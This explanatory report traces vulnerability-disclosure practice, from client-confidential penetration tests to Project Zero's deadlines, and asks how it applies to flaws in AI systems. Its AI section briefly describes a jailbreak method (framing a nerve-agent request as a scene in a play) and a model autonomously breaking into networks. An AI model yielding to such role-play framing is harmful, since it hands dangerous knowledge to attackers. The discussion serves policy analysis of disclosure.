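# Client-owned security assessments, disclosure deadlines, and who should control findings about flaws in AI systems

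## How a flaw is found, reported and made public

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw, usually first to the people who can fix it and often later to the public. Programmers have argued about it since at least the early 1990s, because the details that help customers protect a system also help attackers break into it. When a company hires people to attack its own systems, it normally decides who learns about the flaws they find, and when. An outsider who finds a flaw without being asked to look normally tells the company privately and publishes after a fixed period. Both customs come from ordinary software, and developers, testers and governments now have to work out which of them suits AI models.

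### The vocabulary

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that fix them. Its 2017 publication, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Programming mistakes, design decisions and careless settings can all cause vulnerabilities. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be only to prove that the flaw exists.

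The vendor is the company or project responsible for the flawed product, and that includes volunteers who give their software away. The finder is whoever discovers the flaw, hired or not. A patch is an update that removes the flaw. In *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014), the International Organization for Standardization prefers the broader term "remediation", which also covers changes to a setting or manual. The embargo is the period in which only the finder, the vendor and those they tell are meant to know about the flaw.

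CERT/CC distinguishes a product, such as Windows 11, from an instance of it, such as one company's server running Windows 11. An owner who protects one instance does not protect anyone else's, and usually only the vendor can repair the product itself.

### One flaw, two routes

In an invented example, four hundred employers run payroll software from the same vendor on their own servers. Their staff log in to read payslips and set the bank account that receives their wages. Because of a mistake in the login page, the program skips the password check when a request has no password field. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can log in as that employee and redirect the next month's pay.

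On the first route, the vendor hires a tester to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. The tester finds the bypass on the third day and writes it up. The contract lets the vendor control who sees the report, which makes this a client-owned assessment, and forbids the tester to tell anyone else. Only the tester, perhaps a colleague or two, and a handful of the vendor's staff know about the flaw. The vendor then decides whether it is serious, whether to spend money on it this quarter, and whether to tell the four hundred employers that it existed.

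If the vendor fixes the flaw, it releases a patch, possibly under a label such as "security improvements", and the report stays unpublished. If the vendor doesn't fix it, the tester is still not allowed to disclose it, and the employers go on trusting the login page until an attacker or a later test finds the same flaw.

The client may be one of the employers rather than the vendor. That employer can put its own login page behind an internal network within the hour. It can then choose whether to tell the vendor, and until it does, the other 399 employers remain exposed.

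On the second route, a researcher whom nobody has hired notices the missing check, sends the vendor the steps to reproduce the flaw, and announces that she will publish in 90 days. ISO divides the response that should follow into five stages. First, the vendor receives the report, which it should acknowledge within seven calendar days. Second, it verifies the flaw by trying to reproduce it. Third, it develops a remedy and tests that it works and breaks nothing else. Fourth, it releases the remedy. Fifth, it collects reports of anything that went wrong.

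During the embargo, only the finder and a few engineers know about the flaw, almost the same people as on the first route. The vendor still decides whether and how to repair the product, but it can no longer decide whether the public finds out.

When disclosure goes smoothly, as CERT/CC outlines it, the vendor tells the researcher when the patch will be ready, she may test it, and the two exchange drafts of their advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw and its remedy. They publish on the same day, and the flaw receives a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The four hundred employers must then install the patch. Until they do, they are in the patch gap, and attackers can read the advisory too. If the vendor had run the payroll system as an online service on its own machines, it could have installed the fix itself and nearly closed the gap.

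If the vendor never answers, the researcher has options short of publishing everything. She can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact the vendor for her. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris suggested an advisory with limited details and a workaround but no demonstration code. CERT/CC's reasons for publishing ahead of schedule include a vendor's silence, bad faith or denial that the flaw exists, as well as evidence of attacks.

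Otherwise, she publishes on day 90. The employers, now aware of the flaw, can shut off remote login, complain to the vendor or change supplier. But thieves also learn of the flaw and may rob them that week. Matt Thomlinson, who ran security for Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, wrote in Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that ten years' experience had shown that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public. He gave no figures and spoke for a vendor, but few advocates of publication would deny that it carries some risk.

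The first route leaves the employers exposed without their knowledge, possibly for years, while the second exposes them openly on a known date. Which is worse depends a good deal on whether an attacker already knows about the flaw, and usually neither the finder nor the vendor can tell. ISO calls any attempt to predict this "fraught with uncertainty" and says the most conservative assumption is that attackers can and will use the flaw, and may have done so already.

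### From secrecy to time limits

The researcher's announced date would have looked odd in the early 1990s. Paul Vixie, a programmer defending CERT/CC against its critics, described the usual order of events in *Re: Pro Disclosure* (1994). Attackers find a hole and use it. A defender notices and tells CERT/CC, which tells the vendors. Some produce a patch and others ignore the message. CERT/CC then announces the hole without giving details and points to any available patches and workarounds.

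Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, complained that the advisories often gave so little detail that he was left wondering what the bug was. He agreed with a correspondent who had objected that such advisories did not help people decide whether they were at risk if their software came from an unlisted vendor or from no vendor.

Both messages appeared on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993 as an open forum for discussing vulnerabilities. According to a 1999 article from the computing association USENIX, lists like this led to the rise of "full disclosure", the practice of giving every detail to everyone at once. Its supporters argued that users needed to know immediately about a flaw that attackers might already be using, and that a vendor facing public embarrassment would work faster. Another writer for USENIX described open communication between finders and vendors as "more of a myth than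 anything", and reported that some finders attached working exploit code to hurry the vendor.

The firewall and intrusion-detection expert Marcus Ranum argued against full disclosure at the Black Hat security conference in July 2000. According to ZDNet, he said it was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning people who run attack tools that others have written, and urged his audience to keep security holes secret.

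CERT/CC took a middle position three months later. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), written by its vulnerability team leader, explained that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. A vendor could no longer keep a flaw quiet at CERT/CC merely by not finishing the patch. CERT/CC could publish earlier or later if attacks had begun, if the threat was unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair required a change to an established technical standard. It would tell vendors its plans and negotiate other dates where necessary. It would still not publish exploits, as Government Technology noted at the time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

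Most vendors preferred what they called "responsible disclosure". Microsoft acknowledged that vendors generally defined this as the finder telling only the vendor about a flaw until the vendor issued a patch. Taken literally, that definition keeps a flaw secret forever if the vendor never fixes it.

In July 2010, seven members of Google's security team complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) that vendors were increasingly invoking responsible disclosure to put off repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while criminals rediscovered the same flaws with the same tools. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software, with shorter deadlines where attackers seemed to know about the flaw already. In September they clarified that they had set the limit by asking how long users should remain exposed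 before it was better for them to know enough to act for themselves, for example by switching off the affected service. They did not expect vendors to fix every flaw in 60 days, and they did not mean the limit as a punishment.

Also in July 2010, Microsoft changed its term from "responsible" to "coordinated" vulnerability disclosure. Each side had been using the old term against the other, with vendors calling it irresponsible to publish without a patch and finders calling it irresponsible to leave a flaw unpatched. The policy itself changed less than the name. Under Microsoft's version, the finder gives the vendor the chance to offer a fully tested update before any details come out, and earlier publication is appropriate only if attacks are under way. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010) pointed out that Microsoft, unlike Google, had set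 no time limit. Moussouris defended the slower pace by writing that even a 1% failure rate in testing an update could affect millions of customers.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 followed in February 2014. ISO wrote it for vendors, and much of it covers administrative tasks such as publishing an address for reports, offering a secure way to send them, keeping the finder informed and issuing an advisory that users can act on. ISO replaced it with a second edition in October 2018 and confirmed that edition in 2024.

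People who use the word "coordinated" disagree about who sets the disclosure date. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, applies "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" to the older practice in which the vendor always chooses the date, and contrasts it with the team's own fixed deadline. That deadline is now 90 days and is due to fall to 30 by January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). In one version of CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the finder imposes the timetable under "responsible" disclosure and negotiates it under "coordinated" disclosure, but another version of the page treats the two terms as synonyms.

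In its broad sense, which is the safest to assume, coordinated disclosure means that the finder tells the vendor privately first and the flaw becomes public later, usually by an agreed or announced date. A company that promises coordinated disclosure has therefore not said who picks that date. A disclosure deadline is a narrower term for the date on which the finder will publish whether or not a fix exists.

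### Four kinds of AI flaw

AI enters this history in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, AI models now find flaws in ordinary software, which is one reason deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will give other vendors 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws that Claude finds and Anthropic reports from January 2027 onward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Second, AI products have flaws of their own, and "AI flaw" can mean four different things.

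The most familiar kind of flaw is a software bug in an AI product. For example, an error in a chat service's website might let a customer read a stranger's conversations by changing one number in the address. This bug doesn't involve the model, and the developer can patch it in the same way as the payroll login flaw.

Another kind of flaw is a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent might do so if the user asks for the explanation as a scene in a play. The finding is then nearly the same as the exploit, because an attacker could use the prompt that proves the flaw to the developer.

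An AI system can behave harmfully or unreliably without an attacker. For example, a model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' notes might occasionally double a drug dose. This is hard to describe as a violation of a security policy, and the usual reason for an embargo mostly doesn't apply. Keeping the problem secret from doctors wouldn't protect patients, whereas telling them would let them start checking doses the same day.

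The last kind is an undeclared dangerous capability. For example, an evaluator (an outside body that tests a model, usually with access granted by its developer) might discover that the model can break into a company's network and take it over without human help, and that the developer has told nobody. The flaw is the gap between what the model can do and what its developer has disclosed, not a fault in the model itself, and it is not obvious how to patch that. The people with most reason to want the information, such as governments and network owners, may not be the developer's customers.

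CERT/CC ran into a version of this difficulty when it published a notice about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors, will misclassify some inputs that an adversary has altered to fool it. It was unclear whom a finder should tell. The inventors of the method had not deployed it in anyone's product, the companies that had deployed it were too many to list, and outsiders often could not tell which products contained such a model. CERT/CC concluded that the traditional assumption that the vendor is best placed to fix a problem may not suit some problems in AI. A finder can report a flaw in a single developer's model to that developer, but a jailbreak that works on five companies' models again raises the question of whom to tell.

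People could disagree about who should control the payroll login finding while agreeing on what the finding was, who could repair it and what a repair would look like. With AI flaws, those points vary by kind, so a rule that works for the leaking chat service may be a bad one for the doubled dose or the undeclared capability. For each kind, should the developer, the finder or someone independent of both decide who hears of the finding and when?

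## The case for letting the client control the report

A hired tester and her client usually agree in the contract, before testing begins, on who may hear about any flaws she finds. Both have good reasons to keep the report private, but the client can also use that privacy to hide a bad result.

### What the contract covers

Much of what a penetration tester does would be a crime in many countries without permission. The paperwork therefore begins with the client listing the systems the tester may attack, known as the scope, and authorising the attack. Under the *Terms & Conditions* of one supplier on the British government's Digital Marketplace, an online catalogue of technology services, the customer accepts that the supplier may carry out an "invasive, destructive penetration test". The customer also agrees to back up its systems, warn its hosting company of the test date and provide a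 24-hour emergency contact.

Under these terms, the supplier owns the report even though the client has paid for it. The supplier "shall retain ownership of all Supplier IPRs" (intellectual property rights), which are defined to include the rights in the report and its drafts.

The client's control comes from confidentiality instead. During the contract and for three years afterwards, neither side may disclose "any confidential information concerning the business, affairs, customers, clients or suppliers" of the other. The tester may share such information with colleagues and advisers who need it for the job, or where a law, court or regulator requires it. A separate publicity clause requires both parties to approve any public disclosure about the contract or its subject matter. The tester therefore may not publish the report without the client's approval, even though she owns the copyright,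 and the client would apparently need her approval to publish it too.

Three years is about twelve times the 90 days that uninvited researchers commonly allow. The word "suppliers" matters too, because testers often find flaws in products that their client only uses. In 2006 a tester asked a mailing list whether they could publish a flaw found at a customer's site if they didn't name the customer. The flaw was in an application that banks used widely but outsiders could rarely get access to test. In *Publishing Findings on Commercial Applications*, mikeiscool (2006) replied, "Most likely you can't, because your contract will say so." Such a contract could keep every other bank from learning about the flaw, although the client had paid for a test of its own site.

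The client usually receives several documents and can show different ones to different people. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting*, a guide for testers, divides the full report into an executive summary for managers and a technical report for the people who will fix the flaws. Its sample executive summary rates the client's overall risk as seven, or "ELEVATED", mainly because the public website still used default passwords. The technical report sets out each step of the attack, the access it gained and the defences that detected it. Many testers will also write an attestation letter, a page or so confirming that they tested certain systems on certain dates, often without listing what they found.

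After the client has made repairs, the tester can repeat the attacks to see whether they still work. Under *Terms & Conditions*, this retest is free if, within 90 days of receiving the report, the client arranges it and makes the recommended repairs "deemed to be required by the Customer". The client therefore decides which repairs the free retest requires. A client who misses the 90-day limit pays for the retest, but the findings remain unpublished.

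### Why clients and testers want privacy

The best argument for this arrangement is that it gets testers into systems that nobody else can lawfully examine. A researcher can take apart software she has bought, but only a hired tester can lawfully break into a hospital's live records to test its defences. The tester may see patients' names or employees' salaries, and under the British terms she may handle that data only on the client's written instructions and must delete or return it when told to. Few hospitals would admit a tester who remained free to write publicly about what she found.

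A thorough test also needs the client's help. *Misinterpreted*, an article by the testing firm Include Security, lists reasons a test may find little, such as missing source code, missing test accounts and features that don't work in the test environment. The client's staff have to supply the code and accounts and get the features working. They also have to admit to known weaknesses, such as a server nobody has updated since 2019, and they will do so more readily if their answers stay confidential. A lawyer interviewed for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) said that "you also need candor to improve the system", and worried that a frank written assessment would become a roadmap for people suing the client.

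A published report would also help attackers. A technical report written to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard describes how the tester moved from a minor account to the core systems, where the valuable data was and which alarms failed to go off. It may also map the company's employees from public sources. Waiting until the client finishes its repairs wouldn't remove all the danger, because clients leave some flaws open on purpose. Include Security considers this reasonable where a repair would cost more than it is worth to the business, since testers don't know the client's budget or its tolerance for risk.

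Outsiders often have little use for a report's details. If one employer has misconfigured its own firewall, nobody else can repair it. This argument is much weaker for a flaw in payroll software that four hundred employers share.

Defenders of client control also predict that companies would test less if they had to publish. Most don't have to hire a tester, and a nervous company could skip the test or limit it to the systems it expected to pass. American courts rarely let a company withhold a penetration-test report from people who sue it, so clients already run some risk that the report will come out. Most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this risk deterred testing more in theory than in practice, because the benefits of finding flaws early far outweighed it. A few lawyers thought it did deter some clients. But a lawsuit is a remote possibility, while a duty to publish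 would affect every client after every test, so publication could still reduce testing even if the fear of lawsuits has had little effect.

Some clients publish voluntarily. In the State of New Jersey's *July 24 2007 Transcript* (2007), a speaker at a hearing on voting machines said the state had hired the New Jersey Institute of Technology to test the machines and had published the reports. The US government's Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP) released laboratory and penetration tests that it had relied on in considering internet voting, along with a list of their limitations, including that the vendors had supplied no source code. Publishing took less courage than it would for a client whose own network had been tested, because these clients were public bodies examining companies' products and much of any embarrassment would have fallen on the manufacturers.

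Clients more often show the report privately to selected people. Include Security expects its clients' customers and auditors to read its reports, because many organisations won't buy software without evidence of independent testing. The report is then a sales document as well as a list of repairs, so the client has a reason to want a flattering one.

### How a bad result disappears

Include Security opens its article with the complaint "I can't show this to my customers! I need a clean report!" A client can get a clean report without asking anyone to lie, by leaving its oldest server out of the scope, buying only one week of testing for a very large application, or withholding the source code. These choices may be innocent, since some companies can only afford a week. But the firm points out that a short, constrained test that finds nothing is less informative than a thorough one that finds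 real flaws.

An honest report lists such limits. Testers who follow the Penetration Testing Execution Standard must also record any change to the objectives during the test and attach the letter that amended them. These details protect customers only if they read the whole report rather than a single page of it.

The wording can change before the report is final. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed lawyers who oversaw security assessments for clients that had not yet suffered a breach. One said that assessments were often "toned down", and that particularly negative ones never reached the client. Another removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". A third, faced with a terrible assessment, told the testers to "just keep this in draft form" and not write a final report.

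In their defence, the lawyers said that testing firms exaggerate to sell more work. One described reports covered in red warnings as "a plaintiff's dream". They are probably partly right, because a tester who also sells repairs profits when the client is alarmed. Still, a lawyer who stops a bad report from reaching the client keeps it from the people who were supposed to act on it.

A client can also leave the wording alone and show customers only the summary, which may give the overall score without listing the flaws that remain open. An attestation letter may reveal even less, because a tester could truthfully write the same letter after finding no flaws or forty. A remediation report is much more useful because it records what the client has repaired and what it has chosen to leave. Include Security also puts the client's reasons for accepting a risk in that report, so that readers can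 judge them.

### Hiring the tester through a lawyer

Some companies go further and have their lawyers hire the tester. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to communications with a consultant whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product immunity exempts material that lawyers or their consultants prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect.

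Hiring penetration testers through a lawyer seldom makes their report privileged. In *Think that having your lawyer engage your penetration testing consultancy will help*, a guest post for Include Security, the lawyer Neil Jacobs warns that privilege probably won't cover a report that a lawyer simply passes on with a "here it is". Schwarcz and colleagues agree that courts will rarely protect tests done before a breach, because the client isn't expecting a particular lawsuit and testing is routine maintenance. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross was breached in 2015, it tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court rejected the privilege claim, calling the audits normal business functions even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them.

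Jacobs describes two rulings on reports written after a breach to show how narrow the privilege is. In 2019 a thief took the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which reported to the lawyers first. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, initially paid for the work from a business budget, and circulated the report to its board and dozens of technical employees.

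In the Clark Hill case, a Chinese dissident, named in the case as Wengui, hired the law firm Clark Hill to seek asylum for him in the United States. Hackers broke into the firm, and his application appeared online. He sued, and Clark Hill claimed privilege over a consultant's report on the attack. In 2021 a federal court in Washington ordered the firm to hand it over. As Jacobs explains, the judge reasoned that any business would want to know how an attack had happened, whether or not anyone sued. Neither ruling was about a penetration test, and each court ordered the company to give its report to the people suing it, not to publish it.

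Lawyers reacted to the Capital One ruling, and to a similar one against a company called Rutter's, by having less written down. Schwarcz and colleagues carried out 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators (the specialists who work out how a breach happened), insurers, regulators and others. They took notes rather than recordings and later sent participants a summary to correct. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One lawyer recalled commissioning written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most a quarter afterwards. One investigator said lawyers wanted a formal report for under 5% of breaches, since it would have to list "all the screw ups".

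Many of the lawyers considered spoken advice good enough. Investigators mostly disagreed, and one pointed out that it was impractical to read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block. Technical staff also found it harder to persuade their managers to pay for repairs without a written recommendation. Insurers almost never received anything in writing. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, so the reports that were written gave too favourable a picture.

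The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They recruited heavily from law firms that insurers recommend, where the habit of avoiding reports was strongest. But testers still write penetration-test reports, even though these have less legal protection than breach reports. Fear of exposure seems to discourage written reports most when a lawsuit is already likely. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect breach investigations whether or not a lawyer ran them, and in exchange would require companies to disclose specified evidence about what happened.

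### What the card industry makes clients show

Companies that handle card payments already accept a partial version of that exchange. They agree by contract to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). After a breach involving card data, according to Schwarcz and colleagues, a company must let an industry-certified investigator examine what happened, and the payment cards council must receive the results.

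This led the retailer Target to run two investigations after its 2013 breach. Target accepted that the plaintiffs could see the card industry's investigation, but it persuaded a court that the second, run under its lawyers, was privileged. Most of the lawyers interviewed said this was not common, and one thought it would be useless where the card industry had not required its own investigation.

PCI DSS also requires regular penetration tests. An assessor checking whether a company complies can ask for the results, but the company doesn't have to publish them or show them to cardholders. It can sometimes keep its own doubts about compliance private too. In a case involving the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected a consultant's pre-breach communications with the company's lawyer because the lawyer had hired the consultant solely to help judge whether Arby's met the card standard.

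### The voting machines that passed

American voting machines are a harder test of client control, because the public relied on laboratory reports it could not read. In the early 2000s, manufacturers paid laboratories called Independent Testing Authorities to check their machines against federal standards, and the reports were confidential. David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a House of Representatives committee in July 2006 that the system was failing and that the laboratories were approving machines with reliability, security and accuracy problems. In the testimony, which OpEdNews reproduced, he blamed the conflict of interest in the laboratories' funding and a lack of transparency that made public oversight difficult.

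The following year, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned her own review of machines that the state had already certified. Her office's *Top-to-Bottom Review* records that she released draft criteria for public comment in March 2007 and hired teams led by University of California scientists. Groups of six or seven read the source code for each system, red teams tried to break in, and a third set of reviewers studied the manuals and had access to the laboratories' reports.

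Bowen published the findings at the end of July. She said the teams had been "able to bypass both physical and software security in every system they tested", according to ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security*. A week later she withdrew approval from systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, then reapproved them with extra security conditions, according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*.

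A spokeswoman for Sequoia objected in IT World Canada that the teams had not followed the procedures of a real election. The objection is fair for the break-ins, since poll workers might notice someone opening a machine, but it is weaker for faults in the code. In her decision, Bowen treated the flaws as serious but accepted that stricter precautions could make the machines usable.

The simplest explanation for the laboratories' failure is that their tests were poor. Michael Richardson, writing for a website that campaigned on voting machines, quoted an assessment according to which a laboratory called CIBER had no standard test methods and relied either on the manufacturers' tests or on new ones devised for each product. A comparison of its reports with those of another laboratory, Wyle, showed that sometimes neither had run a particular test because each expected the other to do it. This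 evidence is second-hand and from a partisan source, but if it is accurate, some machines passed because nobody had tested the relevant part, and publishing the reports would not have supplied the missing test.

Wagner's complaint about payment is plausible, since a laboratory that fails too many machines may lose its customers, but it is harder to prove. Vendors also pay for ordinary penetration tests, which find plenty of flaws, and the University of California's scientists were under contract to a client too. That client, California, wanted to know what was wrong with the machines, whereas a manufacturer seeking certification needed a pass.

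Secrecy probably better explains why the failure lasted than why it began. Anyone able to compare the two laboratories' reports might have spotted the missing tests, but the county officials who bought the machines had to rely on the certificate. Publication might also have embarrassed the laboratories into testing more carefully, although nobody tried publishing the reports and changing nothing else.

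The federal system that replaced the old one doesn't settle the matter, because it changed several things at once. According to *Election Code Voting Systems* (2023), the laboratory now only makes a recommendation, and the US Election Assistance Commission decides whether to certify the machine and posts the information on its website. One laboratory, Wyle, notes in its *Technical Data Package Review Summary Report*, posted on that site, that the manufacturer at first submitted incomplete information about its test cases. A county official can now read that before buying the machine.

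Publishing the results did not give California control over the tests themselves. A fourth manufacturer, Election Systems & Software, provided access too late for the July reports to cover its machines. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that vendors had faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate and predicted that more would refuse. He soon added an update: Bowen, the California Secretary of State, had withdrawn approval from Election Systems & Software's InkaVote Plus system, used in Los Angeles County, because the company had not complied with the review. Her office published source-code and red-team reports on the system that October and approved it again, with conditions, in January 2008.

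## The case for a deadline and the finder's right to publish

California could publish the voting-machine findings because it had hired the people who produced them. An independent researcher who finds a flaw has made no promise to the vendor, so she can also publish, and she can announce a date instead of asking for one. Google's Project Zero team has set such deadlines for more than 2,000 flaws since Google founded it in 2014, and most arguments about disclosure deadlines are at least partly about its rules.

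### Why Google's researchers stopped letting vendors choose

For over a decade, according to Google Project Zero, Google's researchers reported flaws privately, with no deadline, and let each vendor decide when to tell the public. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. The researchers had hoped that vendors would get faster at sorting reports and at writing, testing and releasing patches, but they saw little improvement.

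The team's explanation is that vendors had no incentive to hurry. Suppose the payroll vendor could repair its login page in a week, but the same engineers are building a feature that customers have asked for. The feature brings in money this quarter and the repair doesn't, and the four hundred employers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Next quarter there will be another feature to build, so the repair could be put off again. A publication date gives the vendor a reason to act sooner, because if it misses the date, it has to explain itself to its customers.

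Slow repairs can do harm because attackers also find or buy many of the flaws that researchers report. Project Zero concedes that delay would do no harm if only the vendor and the finder knew about the flaw. The team can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will get, and says only that this happens often enough to influence its policy. The longer the embargo on the payroll flaw lasts, the more time thieves have to find the missing password check themselves.

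The date also has to be hard to move. A vendor that expects an extension whenever it has a good excuse will plan on having an excuse. If it believes the finder will publish, it will usually release a patch first, so the finder seldom has to publish an unpatched flaw. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of the 2,131 flaws in its count while they were still unpatched.

The team thinks publishing details is also useful after the repair. Network administrators can use them to check that a patch works, judge how urgently to install it or look for signs of an attack. Other researchers can look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Attackers often learn the same details by comparing the program before and after the patch, but few defenders have time to do this for every update. This is a good argument for publishing details eventually, but not for publishing them before a patch exists.

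The decade of experience is fairly thin evidence. Google doesn't say how many flaws that experience covered or what number it meant by "many", and the account comes from the people who now set the deadlines. But the main claim requires only that some vendors put off repairs when nothing forces them to act, and Google's security team had complained of exactly that in 2010.

Vendors might also object that a team paid by Google is setting dates for Google's competitors. Project Zero says it treats Google's products like anyone else's and that the rest of the company doesn't normally see its unpublished reports. It also publishes Google's missed deadlines. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were still unfixed after their deadlines. Five were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and the team had reported three of those five in March.

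### From 90 days to "Full X"

Project Zero's original deadline was 90 days, twice as long as CERT/CC's and a month longer than Google's security team had proposed in 2010. If the vendor had not released a patch by then, Project Zero published the technical details.

Early in 2015, Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product under its 90-day deadline, although Microsoft had reportedly said that a patch was two days away, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, so a 90-day deadline can expire just before a release. That February, Google added a 14-day grace period, but only for vendors that had already scheduled a patch within that time. Google (2015) still maintained in its announcement that deadlines worked best "when enforced consistently".

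Under these early rules, the team could publish a flaw's details once a patch was out, so a vendor that worked quickly might give its customers little time to install the patch before the details became public. For flaws reported from 1 January 2020, Project Zero tried a rule called "Full 90", under which it published on day 90 regardless of when, or whether, the vendor released a patch. A vendor could give its users more time by releasing the patch earlier. Vendors were by then fixing 97.7% of reported flaws within the deadline, according to Project Zero's Tim Willis (2020), and the team wanted them to make their repairs more thorough and get users to install them sooner.

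Vendors didn't respond that way. Willis (2021) reported that, after a year, there was no significant change in how quickly they produced patches. Vendors also kept complaining that the details came out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore adopted "90+30", which gave the vendor 90 days to release a patch and, if it met that deadline, gave users another 30 days to install it.

In the two examples in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team published the details on day 77 if the vendor released a patch on day 47, and on day 113 if the vendor released it on day 83. Under Full 90, the details come out on day 90 in both cases, which leaves users 43 days to install the first patch and only seven to install the second. The table gives the publication day under each rule, including the shorter deadlines announced in 2026.

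| Vendor releases a patch on | Full 90 (2020) | 90+30 (2021) | Full 90 (2026) | Full 60 (2027) | Full 30 (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 90 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 90 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, after asking for the grace period | Day 100 | Day 120 | Day 90 (no grace period) | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

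The 90+30 rule gave vendors more time before publication than Full 90 only if they took longer than 60 days to release a patch. For a patch released on day 47, publication came 13 days earlier. Willis called the new rule "a slight regression" in how fast the team released details, and admitted that defenders would find it harder to assess risks and test patches in the meantime. He expected to shorten both periods gradually and thought 84+28 likely for 2022, choosing multiples of seven so that fewer deadlines would fall on a weekend.

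That reduction never came, and the 90+30 rule lasted until November 2026. The main change before then was a trial that began in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team announced that it had done so but withheld the technical details. Willis (2025) wanted the trial to help companies that build products from another vendor's code, because they often take a long time to pass that vendor's fixes on to their own users.

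### What changed in November 2026

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full X" on 13 November 2026. Under the new policy, Project Zero will publish X days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 for now, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028. Vendors lose both the grace period and the extra 30 days for installing patches.

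The team's reasons all concern large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. Attackers can use these models to find and exploit flaws faster, and the models make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw during an embargo. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported now poses "a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported last year" (reprinted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*).

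Attackers can also use the models to turn a patch into a working exploit. Project Zero now assumes, as a rough approximation, that they can do this as soon as the patch appears. If so, withholding the details for another month doesn't hide the flaw from them, and may lead users to think they can safely wait to update.

The remaining reason is workload. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. With a fixed date, it no longer has to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed and whether the grace period applied, as the old rules required. According to Help Net Security, the two sides often went back and forth several times over a single report. Deciding whether a flaw is fixed has also become harder because vendors now sometimes switch off the faulty part of a program while they work on a patch.

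These reasons support different parts of the change. If attackers are finding more of the same flaws, that supports a shorter deadline. If they can exploit patches immediately, that supports dropping the extra 30 days, but it doesn't support publishing a flaw that has no patch, and may even count against it. Project Zero used to defend its deadlines partly by saying that attackers would need to do much more work to turn one of its reports into a practical attack. An attacker who can get a model to do that work gains more from the report than he would have in 2019. The team could reply that the same attacker could probably have used a model to find the flaw himself, which may be true but is hard to check for any particular flaw. The workload argument concerns what Project Zero can manage, and would support a fixed deadline of 120 days equally well.

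Project Zero has brought back Full 90 even though it had abandoned the rule for having no visible effect on vendors. In 2020, the team was trying to make vendors release patches earlier in the 90 days. The team still hopes they will move faster, but the new rule would make sense even if they didn't, provided it is right that secrecy now protects users much less.

### Exceptions, refusals and open reports

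Full X has three formal exceptions. If attackers are already using a flaw, a separate Google policy sets a limit of seven days. If someone else has already published the details, Project Zero may publish its own. A vendor can also ask the team to publish details of a flaw in its product.

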